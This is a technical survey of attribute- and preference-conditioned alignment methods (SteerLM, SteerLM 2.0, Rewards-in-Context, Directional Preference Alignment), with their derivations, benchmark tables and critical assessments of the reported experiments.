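Open Assistant's ratings cover creativity and humour, which matter little when someone wants a contract summarized. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, therefore collected ratings for five other attributes:

- **Helpfulness:** how useful the response is overall.
- **Correctness:** whether it covers everything the prompt asks for, without factual errors.
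- **Coherence:** whether it is clear and consistent.
- **Complexity:** how much expertise someone would need to write it.
- **Verbosity:** how much detail it includes.

NVIDIA's 43B model wrote four responses to each prompt. About 200 annotators in the United States then rated the 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on each attribute.

The training recipe also changed. A regression model, which outputs a number for each attribute instead of writing a string, predicted the labels better. It covered nine attributes, the five new ones and four from Open Assistant. Wang and colleagues also dropped the bootstrapping step because it helped only minimally.

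They trained Llama 2 70B this way and compared it with other models fine-tuned from the same base model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of ten.

| Model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| SteerLM | 7.54 |
| RLHF on HH-RLHF | 7.21 |
| DPO on Open Assistant | 6.98 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 6.94 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, Meta's own RLHF model | 6.86 |
| SFT on Open Assistant | 6.29 |

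Twelve volunteers preferred SteerLM to Llama 2 Chat in 57.5% of comparisons and to the RLHF baseline in 62.9%. The RLHF baseline took five times as much compute as SteerLM, by the paper's estimate.

However, only SteerLM was trained with the HelpSteer ratings. When Wang and colleagues removed those five attributes and kept the ones from Open Assistant, SteerLM's score fell to 6.90, slightly below both DPO models and well below RLHF. Much of its lead therefore came from better labels, which might have improved RLHF or DPO as well.

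Removing attributes one at a time shows that the model uses them. Without the verbosity label, the model's answers were shorter; without the complexity label, they were simpler; and without the correctness label, it did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Removing correctness also lowered the MT-Bench score most, to 6.92. Removing helpfulness, however, raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.561 to 0.575. Wang and colleagues infer that training for helpfulness alone, as standard RLHF does, may reduce accuracy somewhat.

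The labels controlled verbosity more strongly than complexity. Raising the verbosity label increased the average answer length from 422 to 1,125 characters, while raising the complexity label increased the reading level only from about U.S. grade 8.5 to 9.1.

### SteerLM 2.0: training towards the requested labels

The loss in SteerLM's third step raises the probability of responses already in the data. It doesn't measure whether the policy's own responses match the requested labels, so it doesn't penalize those that miss. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proposed SteerLM 2.0 to fix this.

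HelpSteer2 provides better ratings. It has 21,362 responses, two to a prompt, rated on the same five attributes. At least three people rated each response, and the final dataset keeps the three ratings that agreed most. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.79 in the final dataset, but agreement on complexity reached only 0.43. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so the data contains few examples of one without the other, and a model has little chance to learn to control them separately.

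The target is the distribution that Bayes' rule gave in the previous section, now with the requested labels $a$ in place of the scores:

$$p(y \mid a, x) \propto p(a \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x).$$

An SFT model without labels supplies $p(y \mid x)$, and the attribute model supplies $p(a \mid x, y)$.

A regression model gives only one number per attribute, so Wang and colleagues have to turn it into probabilities. They scale the prediction to a value $r$ between 0 and 1 and use a Beta distribution with parameters $24r$ and $24(1-r)$, which is a bell-like curve on that interval with mean $r$. They divide the interval into one bin per label and use the area under the curve in each bin as that label's probability. For a response in the middle of the range, the standard deviation is 0.1, or 0.4 points on the scale from 0 to 4. Labels close to the prediction therefore get some probability, whereas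 exact matching would give them none.

The new policy $q_\theta(y \mid a, x)$ should be as close to the target as possible. Closeness here means a small KL divergence, averaged over prompts and requests:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a,x}\Big[\sum_y p(y \mid a,x)\,\log p(y \mid a,x) \;-\; \sum_y p(y \mid a,x)\,\log q_\theta(y \mid a,x)\Big].$$

The first sum doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the trainer can drop it. This leaves

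$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a,x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid a,x)}\big[\log q_\theta(y \mid a, x)\big].$$

This is the SFT loss on responses drawn from the target distribution. Ordinary SteerLM would minimize this loss if its training data followed that distribution for the labels that users request. The data generally don't, and nobody can sample from the target directly.

Wang and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws from another distribution and corrects for the difference with weights. The original SteerLM model $q'$ writes $n$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to the prompt and the requested labels, and each response gets the weight

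$$w_i = \frac{p(a \mid x, y_i)\; p(y_i \mid x)}{q'(y_i \mid a, x)}, \qquad \bar{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The denominator of Bayes' rule is the same for every response to that prompt and request, so it cancels when the weights are normalized. They then subtract a baseline to make the gradient less noisy. With $b_i = q_\theta(y_i \mid a, x)/q'(y_i \mid a, x)$, normalized to $\bar{b}_i$ in the same way, the gradient is approximately

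$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\bar{w}_i - \bar{b}_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(y_i \mid a, x).$$

Training starts with $q_\theta = q'$, so with ten responses every $\bar{b}_i$ is 0.1. Suppose one response matches the request well and has $\bar{w}_i = 0.4$, while another misses it and has $\bar{w}_i = 0.02$. Their coefficients are 0.3 and −0.08, so the update raises the probability of the first response and lowers that of the second. The original method never lowers a response's probability in this way. However, the model now has to generate new responses during training, ten for each of 20,000 prompts in each of two rounds.

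Wang and colleagues compared SteerLM, DPO and PPO on the same base model, Llama 3 70B, using ratings from HelpSteer2. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard are further tests that use a model as the judge.

| Method | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | **0.633** | 29.2 | **42.5** |
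| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | **33.2** | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | **8.28** | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 leads only on MT-Bench, where it beats the original SteerLM by 0.11 points. On the other three tests it scores slightly below plain SFT, although the gap on Arena Hard is well within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues suggest that it does well on MT-Bench because those prompts combine several requirements, and training on ten similar responses teaches the model which small mistakes matter. They also used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoints to keep, so it is a less independent test than the others.

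The table measures answer quality at only one setting of the labels, so it doesn't show whether SteerLM 2.0 follows requests better, which was the reason for developing it. Wang and colleagues trained and tested it with a single set of labels: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. They say that in theory one should sample many combinations, but they concentrated on producing good answers.

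In the same paper, moving from SFT to the original SteerLM raised the MT-Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44 with Open Assistant as training data, but only from 7.96 to 8.17 with the stronger, mostly synthetic dataset behind the table. Labels help more with Open Assistant because its answers vary widely in quality, whereas asking for a good response changes less when nearly every training response is already good.

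### A re-implementation that drifted

A team outside NVIDIA got much worse results from its own version of SteerLM. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) developed ALT, which conditions a model on short phrases instead of numbers. They compared it with SteerLM on the HH-RLHF dialogues, using Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. GPT-3.5 sorted each response into one of four categories. For the best category, the ALT prompt included "Harmless and very helpful", and the SteerLM prompt included `harmful:0,helpful:2`.

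Over 20 rounds of training, ALT increased the number of harmless and very helpful responses by 49% and halved the number of harmful ones. The SteerLM version did not produce more helpful responses than the SFT model it started from. It became less harmful by refusing questions or giving unrelated answers.

Its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a reference model, also rose far above that of the SFT model. High perplexity isn't always bad, since the human-preferred responses in the dataset had a perplexity of about 190, but the published sample suggests real damage. When asked how to prank a sister by refilling her shampoo bottle, the model repeatedly wrote that the sister was not a person living in the world.

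Abadal Lloret and colleagues list several differences between their re-implementation and the original SteerLM. They used GPT-3.5 instead of a trained attribute prediction model, and their label strings had only two attributes and four possible combinations. The largest difference is in the training data. Dong and colleagues ran one long round of SFT on existing conversations, then at most one round on the model's own responses. The re-implementation trained on the model's own responses in every round, with far fewer examples each time. Neither version has a KL penalty, but most of the original's training text came from fixed datasets, which limits how far the model can drift.

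None of this fully explains the failure, because ALT used the same procedure without a KL penalty and stayed close to the SFT model. The phrases may have helped because a model learns something about what "very helpful" means in pretraining, but has to learn what `helpful:2` means during fine-tuning. The result suggests that numerical labels can be risky when a small model is repeatedly trained on its own outputs, but it doesn't show that the original recipe is unstable at 13 or 43 billion parameters.

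### Later use at NVIDIA

All of these results come from models of 2023 and 2024, when SteerLM was part of NVIDIA's regular toolkit. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes the company's alignment software, lists it as a major method alongside RLHF and DPO. According to Wang and colleagues, NVIDIA also used it to fine-tune some of the in-house models that wrote responses for HelpSteer2, and generated some of those responses with random labels to get more varied styles. NVIDIA's tutorial for Llama 2 70B, *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, covers the first three steps but omits bootstrapping for simplicity.

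NVIDIA stopped actively maintaining *NeMo-Aligner* in May 2025 and archived it that November, according to the software's repository page. The page now directs users to a newer library called NeMo RL.

NVIDIA's newer models are trained differently. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists SFT, reinforcement learning across many task environments, and RLHF as its post-training stages. Users can switch the model's reasoning on or off and limit its length, but these controls are not scores for the quality or style of an answer. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes the same reinforcement learning on many tasks at once for the whole model family, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also relies on several stages of reinforcement learning, including RLHF. None of these reports lists attribute-conditioned SFT as a stage, so NVIDIA appears to have dropped SteerLM as a main training method for the Nemotron 3 family.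 Researchers elsewhere still use SteerLM-style models as baselines, as in *Steerable by Design* (2026).

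## Rewards-in-Context: turning preference weights into target scores

In SteerLM, users choose a number for each attribute, and they can easily choose a combination that no good response has. In Rewards-in-Context (RiC), they choose preference weights instead, such as 80% on harmlessness and 20% on helpfulness, and a formula turns these weights into the target scores that go into the prompt. Yang and colleagues designed the method to cover the whole trade-off between several scores with a single model. It has an offline training stage, an online training stage and a rule for inference.

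### Training on old and new responses

The offline stage is ordinary relabelling and reward-conditioned SFT on standardized scores. Yang and colleagues train the pretrained model this way for 20,000 steps with a batch size of eight. In a trial with a single score, responses to test prompts scored higher as the target score rose, and the rest of the method depends on this pattern.

In the online stage, the model writes the responses near the Pareto front that the dataset lacks:

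1. The trainer draws 20,000 prompts from the training set and gives each one target scores near the front. Every score except one gets its maximum, and the remaining one gets a random value from its range.
2. The model writes a response to each prompt.
3. The reward models score the responses, and a filter removes weak ones.
4. The model trains for another 4,000 steps on the responses that remain, relabelled with the scores they attained.

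Yang and colleagues call the filter multi-objective rejection sampling. Each score has a threshold at its 0.7 quantile, the value that 70% of scores fall below. The filter discards a response only if all its scores are at or below their thresholds.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.5, which is roughly what they would be for normally distributed, standardized scores. The filter removes a response with scores (0.4, 0.4). It keeps one with (2, −3), since a user who cares only about the first score may want it. But it also keeps (0.6, −3), although (2, −3) dominates it. If the two scores were independent and the new responses followed the distribution used to set the thresholds, the filter would remove 49% of them. With three such scores it would remove only 34%, so the filter becomes more lenient as objectives are added.

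To keep the model from drifting, Yang and colleagues also mix in responses from the original dataset that pass the same filter, using half as many of these as new responses. They ran two online iterations for two of their reward pairs and used only offline training in the other text experiments.

### From weights to target scores

The simplest way to turn a weight $w_i$ into a target score $R_i$ is to place it proportionally within the score's range:

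$$R_i = r_i^{\min} + w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}).$$

With scores from −4 to 4, equal weights on two objectives then give targets of (0, 0), which is a request for an average response. The user presumably wanted a response that scored well on both.

Yang and colleagues derive a better mapping from an optimization problem. Let $\phi_i(R_i)$ be the score that a response attains when the target is $R_i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and write $z_i$ for this value. The targets should make the weighted sum of attained scores as large as possible, within a limit on what the model can attain:

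$$\max_{z}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i z_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\lambda_i z_i)^p\Big)^{1/p} \le 1.$$

A further constraint requires an objective with a larger weight to attain a score at least as high as one with a smaller weight. The numbers $\lambda_i \ge 1$ adjust the scale of each objective, and $p>1$ sets how strongly the objectives conflict. With two objectives and both $\lambda_i$ equal to 1, the attainable score combinations fill a quarter circle when $p=2$. When $p=\infty$, they fill the whole square, so a response can reach the maximum score on both objectives.

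For finite $p$ and all $\lambda_i = 1$, the best point lies on the boundary, because raising any $z_i$ that has a positive weight raises the sum. Setting the derivative of

$$\sum_i w_i z_i - u\Big(\sum_i z_i^p - 1\Big)$$

to zero gives $w_i = u\,p\,z_i^{p-1}$, where $u$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Each $z_i$ is therefore proportional to $w_i^{1/(p-1)}$. Scaling them until $\sum_i z_i^p = 1$ gives

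$$z_i^* = \frac{w_i^{1/(p-1)}}{\Big(\sum_j w_j^{p/(p-1)}\Big)^{1/p}}.$$

Larger weights produce larger values of $z_i^*$, so the solution also satisfies the constraint on their order. Theorem 3.1 in the RiC paper extends this to other values of $\lambda_i$, provided that $w_i^{1/p}/\lambda_i$ has the same order as the weights. The last step is to find the target that produces $z_i^*$. Yang and colleagues treat $\phi_i$ as linear, so that

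$$R_i = r_i^{\min} + z_i^*\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}).$$

At $p=2$, the formula divides the weights by the length of the weight vector. For weights of (0.8, 0.2), the length is $\sqrt{0.68} \approx 0.825$, which gives $z^* \approx (0.970, 0.243)$ and targets of about (3.76, −2.06).

At $p=\infty$, the constraint becomes $\lambda_i z_i \le 1$ for each objective separately, and the solution is $z_i^* = 1/\lambda_i$. If every $\lambda_i$ is 1, all users get the maximum target on every score and their weights have no effect. Yang and colleagues therefore let $\lambda_i$ depend on the weight. It stays at 1 if $w_i$ is at least $1/N$ and is $1/(Nw_i)$ otherwise, which leads to the rule

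$$R_i = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i \ge 1/N,\\ r_i^{\min} + N w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}) & \text{if } w_i < 1/N.\end{cases}$$

Rewards-in-Context uses this rule in its main experiments because the rule is simple. But the theorem does little to justify it, since the weights affect the targets only through this choice of $\lambda_i$.

The table shows the targets under each mapping for scores from −4 to 4.

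| Weights | Linear | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (4, −4) | (4, −4) | (4, −4) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (2.4, −2.4) | (3.76, −2.06) | (4, −0.8) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1.66, 1.66) | (4, 4) |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | −1.33 each | 0.62 each | 4 each |

The linear mapping sets $z_i = w_i$, so its targets for two objectives lie on the straight line between the two extremes. If the real front bulges outwards, the model could beat these targets on both scores. The problem grows with the number of objectives, and with three equal weights the targets correspond to below-average responses.

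The most important of the derivation's several assumptions is that attained scores rise with target scores. If attained scores fell once a target went beyond what the training data cover, the formula would set higher targets that produced lower scores.

The linear form of $\phi_i$ is a stronger assumption, because it means that raising a target from 2 to 4 increases the attained score as much as raising it from 0 to 2. This is doubtful because few responses in the dataset would score near 4. Yang and colleagues set the range by drawing 50,000 numbers from a normal distribution and taking the largest and smallest, usually around ±4, so that a few extreme responses in the dataset would not determine it. Only about one normally distributed score in 32,000 exceeds 4. A dataset of 160,000 such responses would have about five above 4 on any one score and probably none above 4 on two unrelated scores,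 so the request (4, 4) relies on extrapolation.

The formula also assumes that each attained score depends only on its own target. In practice, a higher target for helpfulness may reduce harmlessness. The formula accounts for such conflicts only through the limit on attainable score combinations. The shape of that limit is set by the choice of $p$ rather than measured, and it is the same for every prompt. The theorem gives the best targets within this simplified model but does not guarantee that the resulting responses are Pareto-optimal.

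A weight of zero becomes a request for the lowest score, which will matter in the comparison with Directional Preference Alignment.

### Results with Llama-2 7B

Yang and colleagues tested RiC on two tasks, each with three reward models. Helpful Assistant uses the HH-RLHF dialogues and reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. Reddit Summary has 14,900 posts. Two of its reward models, trained on different data, predict which summaries people prefer, and the third scores how faithful a summary is to the post. For each setting of the weights, the models answered 2,000 test prompts, and the plots show the average scores.

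The two-objective experiments paired helpfulness with harmlessness and with humour, and faithfulness with each of the two preference scores. The baselines were rewarded soups and PPO on weighted rewards at five weight settings. RiC's curve lay outside both baselines' curves on all four pairs, and RiC used roughly a tenth of PPO's GPU hours.

In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) later ran the same baselines on LLaMA-7B, with equal weights on two objectives. RiC was one of the methods they wanted to beat, so they had no obvious reason to favour it over PPO.

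| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summary preference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on weighted rewards | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.78 | −0.66 |
| Rewarded soups | −0.11 | 0.93 | 0.65 | −0.64 |
| RiC, offline only | 0.10 | 1.86 | 1.15 | −0.21 |
| RiC with online stage | **0.34** | **2.00** | **1.35** | **−0.21** |

RiC with the online stage beats PPO on all four scores, though only barely on harmlessness. Its lead is less clear with three objectives. On Helpful Assistant, it scored 0.03 for harmlessness, 1.31 for helpfulness and 0.65 for humour, against 0.31, 0.76 and −0.35 for PPO. PPO was more harmless, so neither method dominates. PPO's harmlessness and helpfulness scores are identical to two decimal places whether or not humour is an objective, and its first two scores on Reddit Summary also stay the same when a third is added. Liu and colleagues may have reused one PPO model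 per task, in which case one of the two comparisons on each task is between models trained on different objectives.

In their own test with all three Helpful Assistant scores, Yang and colleagues found that PPO on a single reward did well on that reward and worse on the others. With equal weights, RiC had the most balanced scores. Across 13 weight settings, RiC also had a better front than rewarded soups.

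In one published example, the prompt is a conversation with someone who wants a job as a bank teller under a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed the forged documents they would need. With equal weights, it described an ordinary job application. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied that it didn't understand the question, though a plain refusal would have been better. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could request harmful scores and recommend additional checks and filters.

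The comparison with PPO has two weaknesses. First, the same reward models labelled the training data and scored the results, which leaves open whether people would prefer RiC's answers. This doesn't obviously favour RiC, since PPO was trained on those reward models too. Second, PPO had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.2, while RiC had none. A smaller penalty might have given PPO higher scores, though perhaps with worse text.

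### Does forgetting explain the summaries?

RiC had a large lead on Reddit Summary. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because it could keep the pretrained model's faithfulness while learning what people prefer. The pretrained model does well on faithfulness but poorly on both preference scores. SFT on the preferred summaries raises the preference scores but lowers faithfulness, which they attribute to forgetting. PPO and rewarded soups start from this SFT model and do little to restore faithfulness. RiC starts from the pretrained model instead, and its prompts distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones.

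This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The KL penalty could produce the same pattern without any difference in what the models retain, because it keeps PPO close to an SFT model that already scores poorly on faithfulness. Running PPO from the pretrained model, or RiC from the SFT model, would help distinguish the two explanations.

RiC did less well in a later test. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) compared the three methods on three tasks, each with three equally weighted objectives. For molecules and DNA sequences, the table gives the average reward of the outputs on each model's own Pareto front. For summaries, it gives the average of the three reward scores and ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

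| Task | RiC | PPO on weighted rewards | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | 0.677 | 1.291 | **1.306** |
| DNA sequences | **0.584** | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.452 | 0.453 | **0.473** |

Ghari and colleagues attribute the difference in results between molecules and DNA to the data. The labelled molecules differed from those used in pretraining, and reinforcement learning could explore beyond the labelled set to find better ones. The labelled and pretraining DNA data were more alike, so exploration helped less. They describe RiC as relying only on labelled data. If that means they left out its online stage, they tested a weaker version of RiC.

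The summarization result is directly relevant to the forgetting hypothesis. PPO and RiC were almost equal on faithfulness, at 0.653 and 0.650, although RiC had a clear advantage in the earlier experiments. This experiment used a different base model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama already trained to follow instructions. Rewarded soups also benefited from a search over seven sets of merging weights. Ghari and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning won't beat supervised methods such as RiC under all conditions. Likewise, RiC's earlier advantage over PPO may not hold under all conditions.

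### Which parts of the method matter

Yang and colleagues changed one part of RiC at a time. Offline training alone produced a good front, and online training improved it. Liu and colleagues also report gains from online training. With two objectives, it raised harmlessness from 0.10 to 0.34 and summary preference from 1.15 to 1.35, but left faithfulness at −0.21.

Most of the online gain came simply from training on new responses. The filter added only a little, which is unsurprising because it lets many responses through. Mixing in original data did not clearly improve results, and Yang and colleagues consider it optional, though they think it may keep training stable.

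Both nonlinear mappings gave better fronts than the linear one, and $p=2$ and $p=\infty$ performed very similarly. Yang and colleagues take this similarity as evidence that the choice of $p$ matters little, but it also casts doubt on their linear $\phi_i$. At equal weights, one mapping sets targets of (1.66, 1.66) and the other sets targets of (4, 4). If attained scores rose steadily with the targets, the higher targets should produce much better responses. Attained scores probably level off well before 4.

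The failure of the linear mapping is also weak evidence for the theorem. At equal weights, the linear mapping sets average scores as targets, so almost any rule with higher targets would probably do better. A fairer test would compare the derived mappings with a rule that sets similarly high targets but has no theoretical basis, such as the linear targets plus a constant.

The method worked with models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters on harmlessness and helpfulness, and larger models generally produced better Pareto fronts. It did not produce a clear front when the scores were positively correlated.

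Offline RiC also works for image generation. Yang and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion v1.5, which has about a billion parameters, using 120,000 images scored for beauty and for how small the compressed file would be. More weight on beauty gave more detailed images that were harder to compress. The trained model could also beat the original on both scores.

### What separates RiC from SteerLM

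Rewards-in-Context and SteerLM have nearly the same training loss. Yang and colleagues name three differences, but none of their experiments includes SteerLM, so the evidence for each is indirect.

Rewards-in-Context (RiC) points out that SteerLM doesn't consider trade-offs between attributes or aim for the best Pareto front. This is a fair description of SteerLM's goals. The mapping ablation shows that the choice of target scores affects the front, but not how SteerLM would perform with the same targets. SteerLM's labels are numbers in a prompt, so a developer could apply RiC's mapping to them.

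SteerLM has only about ten values per attribute, while RiC has 81 between −4 and 4. Yang and colleagues suspect that having so few values limits SteerLM's generalization to higher scores, but they don't test this by varying only the number of values. Finer scores could even hurt, because each value then has fewer training examples.

The methods also generate new training data differently. SteerLM's bootstrapping draws label combinations from the dataset, whereas RiC requests scores near the Pareto front. The online ablation shows that RiC's new data help, but it doesn't compare them with the same amount of data generated from SteerLM-style requests. The benefit might come just from training on more of the model's own responses.

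### Mappings that depend on the prompt

RiC maps preference weights to target scores in the same way for every prompt, whether it is a medical question or a request for a joke. Yang and colleagues suggested mappings that adapt to the context as future work, and later methods changed the mapping in different ways.

Liu and colleagues train a small network, the adapter, to predict suitable weights from the prompt. To get training examples, they score the preferred response to each prompt with all reward models and convert the scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$ into weights:

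$$w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. The adapter then replaces RiC's random targets in online training and supplies default weights when users don't give any. The prompt contains the weights themselves, so the method doesn't need a mapping to target scores.

In the equal-weight tests with two and three objectives, this method had the best average on nine of ten scores. For example, it scored 0.57 for harmlessness and 2.10 for helpfulness, compared with 0.34 and 2.00 for RiC with its online stage. However, tests with equal weights give little evidence about whether the adapter chooses good weights for individual prompts.

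Replacing scores with weights also loses information. A response with scores (2, 2) and one with (−2, −2) both get weights of (0.5, 0.5). The prompt therefore includes the balance between objectives but not the quality of the response, so any gain in quality has to come from choosing better training responses. A high score also may not mean that an objective is important for a given prompt. Almost any answer to a question about baking bread is harmless, so harmlessness could get a large weight even though it hardly matters there.

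Liu and colleagues also state a theorem that adaptive weights leave a smaller gap to the best possible policy than fixed weights. As printed, it gives lower bounds for both gaps, and a lower bound that shrinks to zero with more data doesn't prove that the gap also shrinks to zero.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) object in *UC-MOA* to the numbers in RiC's prompts, because language models often handle precise quantities poorly. They train a set of small networks that each turn a list of scores into one number. Higher scores always increase this number, but the networks differ in how much each score counts, so each represents a different kind of user. For each training response, the method finds the network that ranks it highest relative to the rest of the data and puts that network's index in the prompt.

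Instead of stating weights, users can rate a few example responses at inference, and the method picks the network that best reproduces their ratings. If users do give weights, these must still be mapped to target scores, and Cheng and colleagues suggest using the linear mapping. The method then picks the network with the highest output for those targets. Because this step compares raw outputs rather than ranks, as training does, a network whose outputs are generally high could be picked for many different users.

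In Cheng and colleagues' plots, the method's fronts lie outside RiC's. They also showed twelve volunteers answers to five prompts that called for humour or helpfulness, and the volunteers preferred the new method's answer in 46 of 60 votes. The reported significance level is $p<0.001$, but the test treats the votes as independent, although all 60 concern the same five pairs of answers. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of replacing numbers with an index, because the networks behind the index changed too.

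*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) drops the mapping from weights to target scores and returns to reinforcement learning. Its prompts state the weights in words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and PPO trains a single model on the reward with those weights. The method doesn't need the score ranges that RiC uses to set targets. It also avoids the loss of information in weight-conditioned SFT, because PPO trains the model to increase the weighted reward, whatever the weights are.

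Training a model this way still requires choosing which weights to train on. Lee and colleagues found that mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, they made the Pareto front collapse, and weights near the extremes restored it. Their method therefore shifts training towards the weights on which the current model does worst. They report that it clearly outperforms other single-model methods. RiC's online stage involves a similar choice, and its targets always set all scores but one to the maximum, for every pair of objectives.

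## Directional Preference Alignment: directions instead of target scores

SteerLM and RiC both put target scores in the prompt, so a user or a formula has to set them without information about which scores are achievable for that prompt. Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) replaces the targets with a direction. The user states which scores should rise or fall and how much each one matters, and DPA trains the model to write responses whose scores go as far as possible in that direction.

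### Requests that no response can meet

Wang and colleagues, who developed DPA, object to target scores in four steps:

1. Users can request any scores they like.
2. For some prompts, no response has the requested scores.
3. The training data then contain nothing that meets such a request for that prompt, so training doesn't determine how the model should answer it.
4. The output may therefore be uncontrolled.

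Their example is a summary of Romeo and Juliet with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. They think it would be difficult or impossible to write a helpful summary of the play in so few words.

Whether a request is feasible depends on the prompt and the scorer. One word can be a fully helpful answer to a question about the capital of France. Two sentences about Romeo and Juliet may be all the theatre-goer needs, but a reward model has no information about who is asking and will probably give the summary a lower score for leaving out most of the plot. That would make the theatre-goer's request infeasible, even though it is reasonable.

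The third step is too strong. Wang and colleagues count a request as feasible only if the data contain a response to that prompt with exactly those scores. Nearly every request is infeasible by this standard, yet SteerLM models do respond to their labels, presumably by generalizing from other prompts. The objection is stronger for scores that no response could attain, since more data can't make them attainable.

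RiC routinely uses target scores that may be infeasible. With equal weights on two objectives, its rule sets both targets to their maximum, a combination that may be unreachable if the objectives conflict. Yet at equal weights, RiC beat PPO on all four scores in the two-objective tests by Liu, Xu and colleagues, which suggests that infeasible targets don't always lead to uncontrolled output.

The likely explanation is that networks often generalize to a nearby attainable response, as Hu and colleagues' model seems to have done. Yang and colleagues saw a similar potential in their trial with a single score. With one score, "nearby" has a clear meaning. If the target is too high, the nearest attainable response is the one with the highest score.

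With two scores, it is much less clear which output best matches a request. Suppose the model can write three summaries, with invented scores out of 100 for helpfulness and verbosity: an essay (70, 70), a paragraph (62, 45) and a short note (40, 20). A user requests (100, 10). Measured in a straight line, the paragraph is nearest at 52 points, followed by the note at 61 and the essay at 67. If a point of verbosity counts double, the note is nearest. The SFT loss contains no such measure of distance, so the user gets whichever compromise the network has learnt, which may be sensible but isn't one the user chose.

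### From a target to a direction

In DPA, the user chooses it with a preference direction $v = (v_1, \dots, v_k)$, which has one entry per attribute and length one, so $\sum_i v_i^2 = 1$. The reward for a response is

$$R(x, v, y) = v \cdot r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\, r_i(x,y).$$

The policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, v)$ takes the direction as part of its prompt, and training should make the average reward as high as possible over the directions that users are likely to choose:

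$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim \mathcal{P}_v}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,v)}\big[v\cdot r(x,y)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_v$ is the distribution of those directions. The table shows $v \cdot r$ for the three summaries, with the highest value in each row in bold.

| Direction | Essay (70, 70) | Paragraph (62, 45) | Note (40, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | **70** | 62 | 40 |
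| (0.8, −0.6) | 14 | **22.6** | 20 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 12.1 | **14.2** |

The ratio of the two entries determines how much helpfulness the user will give up for a less verbose response. At (0.8, −0.6), the user will give up at most 0.75 points of helpfulness to lower verbosity by one point. Going from the essay to the paragraph lowers helpfulness by 8 points and verbosity by 25, a loss of 0.32 points of helpfulness per point of verbosity, so the user prefers the paragraph. Going from the paragraph to the note loses 0.88 per point, which is above the limit of 0.75. At (0.71, −0.71) the limit is one point, so a user with that direction prefers the note to the paragraph.

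For every direction $v$, at least one of the responses the model could write has the highest $v \cdot r$. Wang and colleagues call this a feasibility guarantee. Using a direction also lets the trade-off adapt to the prompt. With the same direction, the best response may be one word for the capital of France and a paragraph for the play, whereas a fixed pair of target scores would set the same verbosity for both.

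However, the guarantee is only that a best response exists. The trained model may still fail to write it, particularly for directions unlike those in training. If every training direction discourages verbosity, the model must extrapolate when asked for more verbosity, just as it must for an unusual target score.

Directions also cannot specify a fixed level of an attribute, as target scores can. A direction sets only the trade-off between attributes, and the resulting levels depend on the prompt. With target scores, a user who needs every summary to fit on a small screen could request a verbosity of 20 each time.

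A direction with no negative entries carries the same information as preference weights. For example, dividing the direction (0.6, 0.8) by the sum of its entries gives weights of 3/7 and 4/7, which rank all responses in the same order. DPA is more flexible than preference weights because its directions can have negative entries.

### Ignoring an attribute and wanting less of it

A user who doesn't care about length and one who dislikes long answers can choose different directions. With (1, 0), verbosity has no effect on the ranking, while with (0.8, −0.6), each additional point of verbosity lowers the reward.

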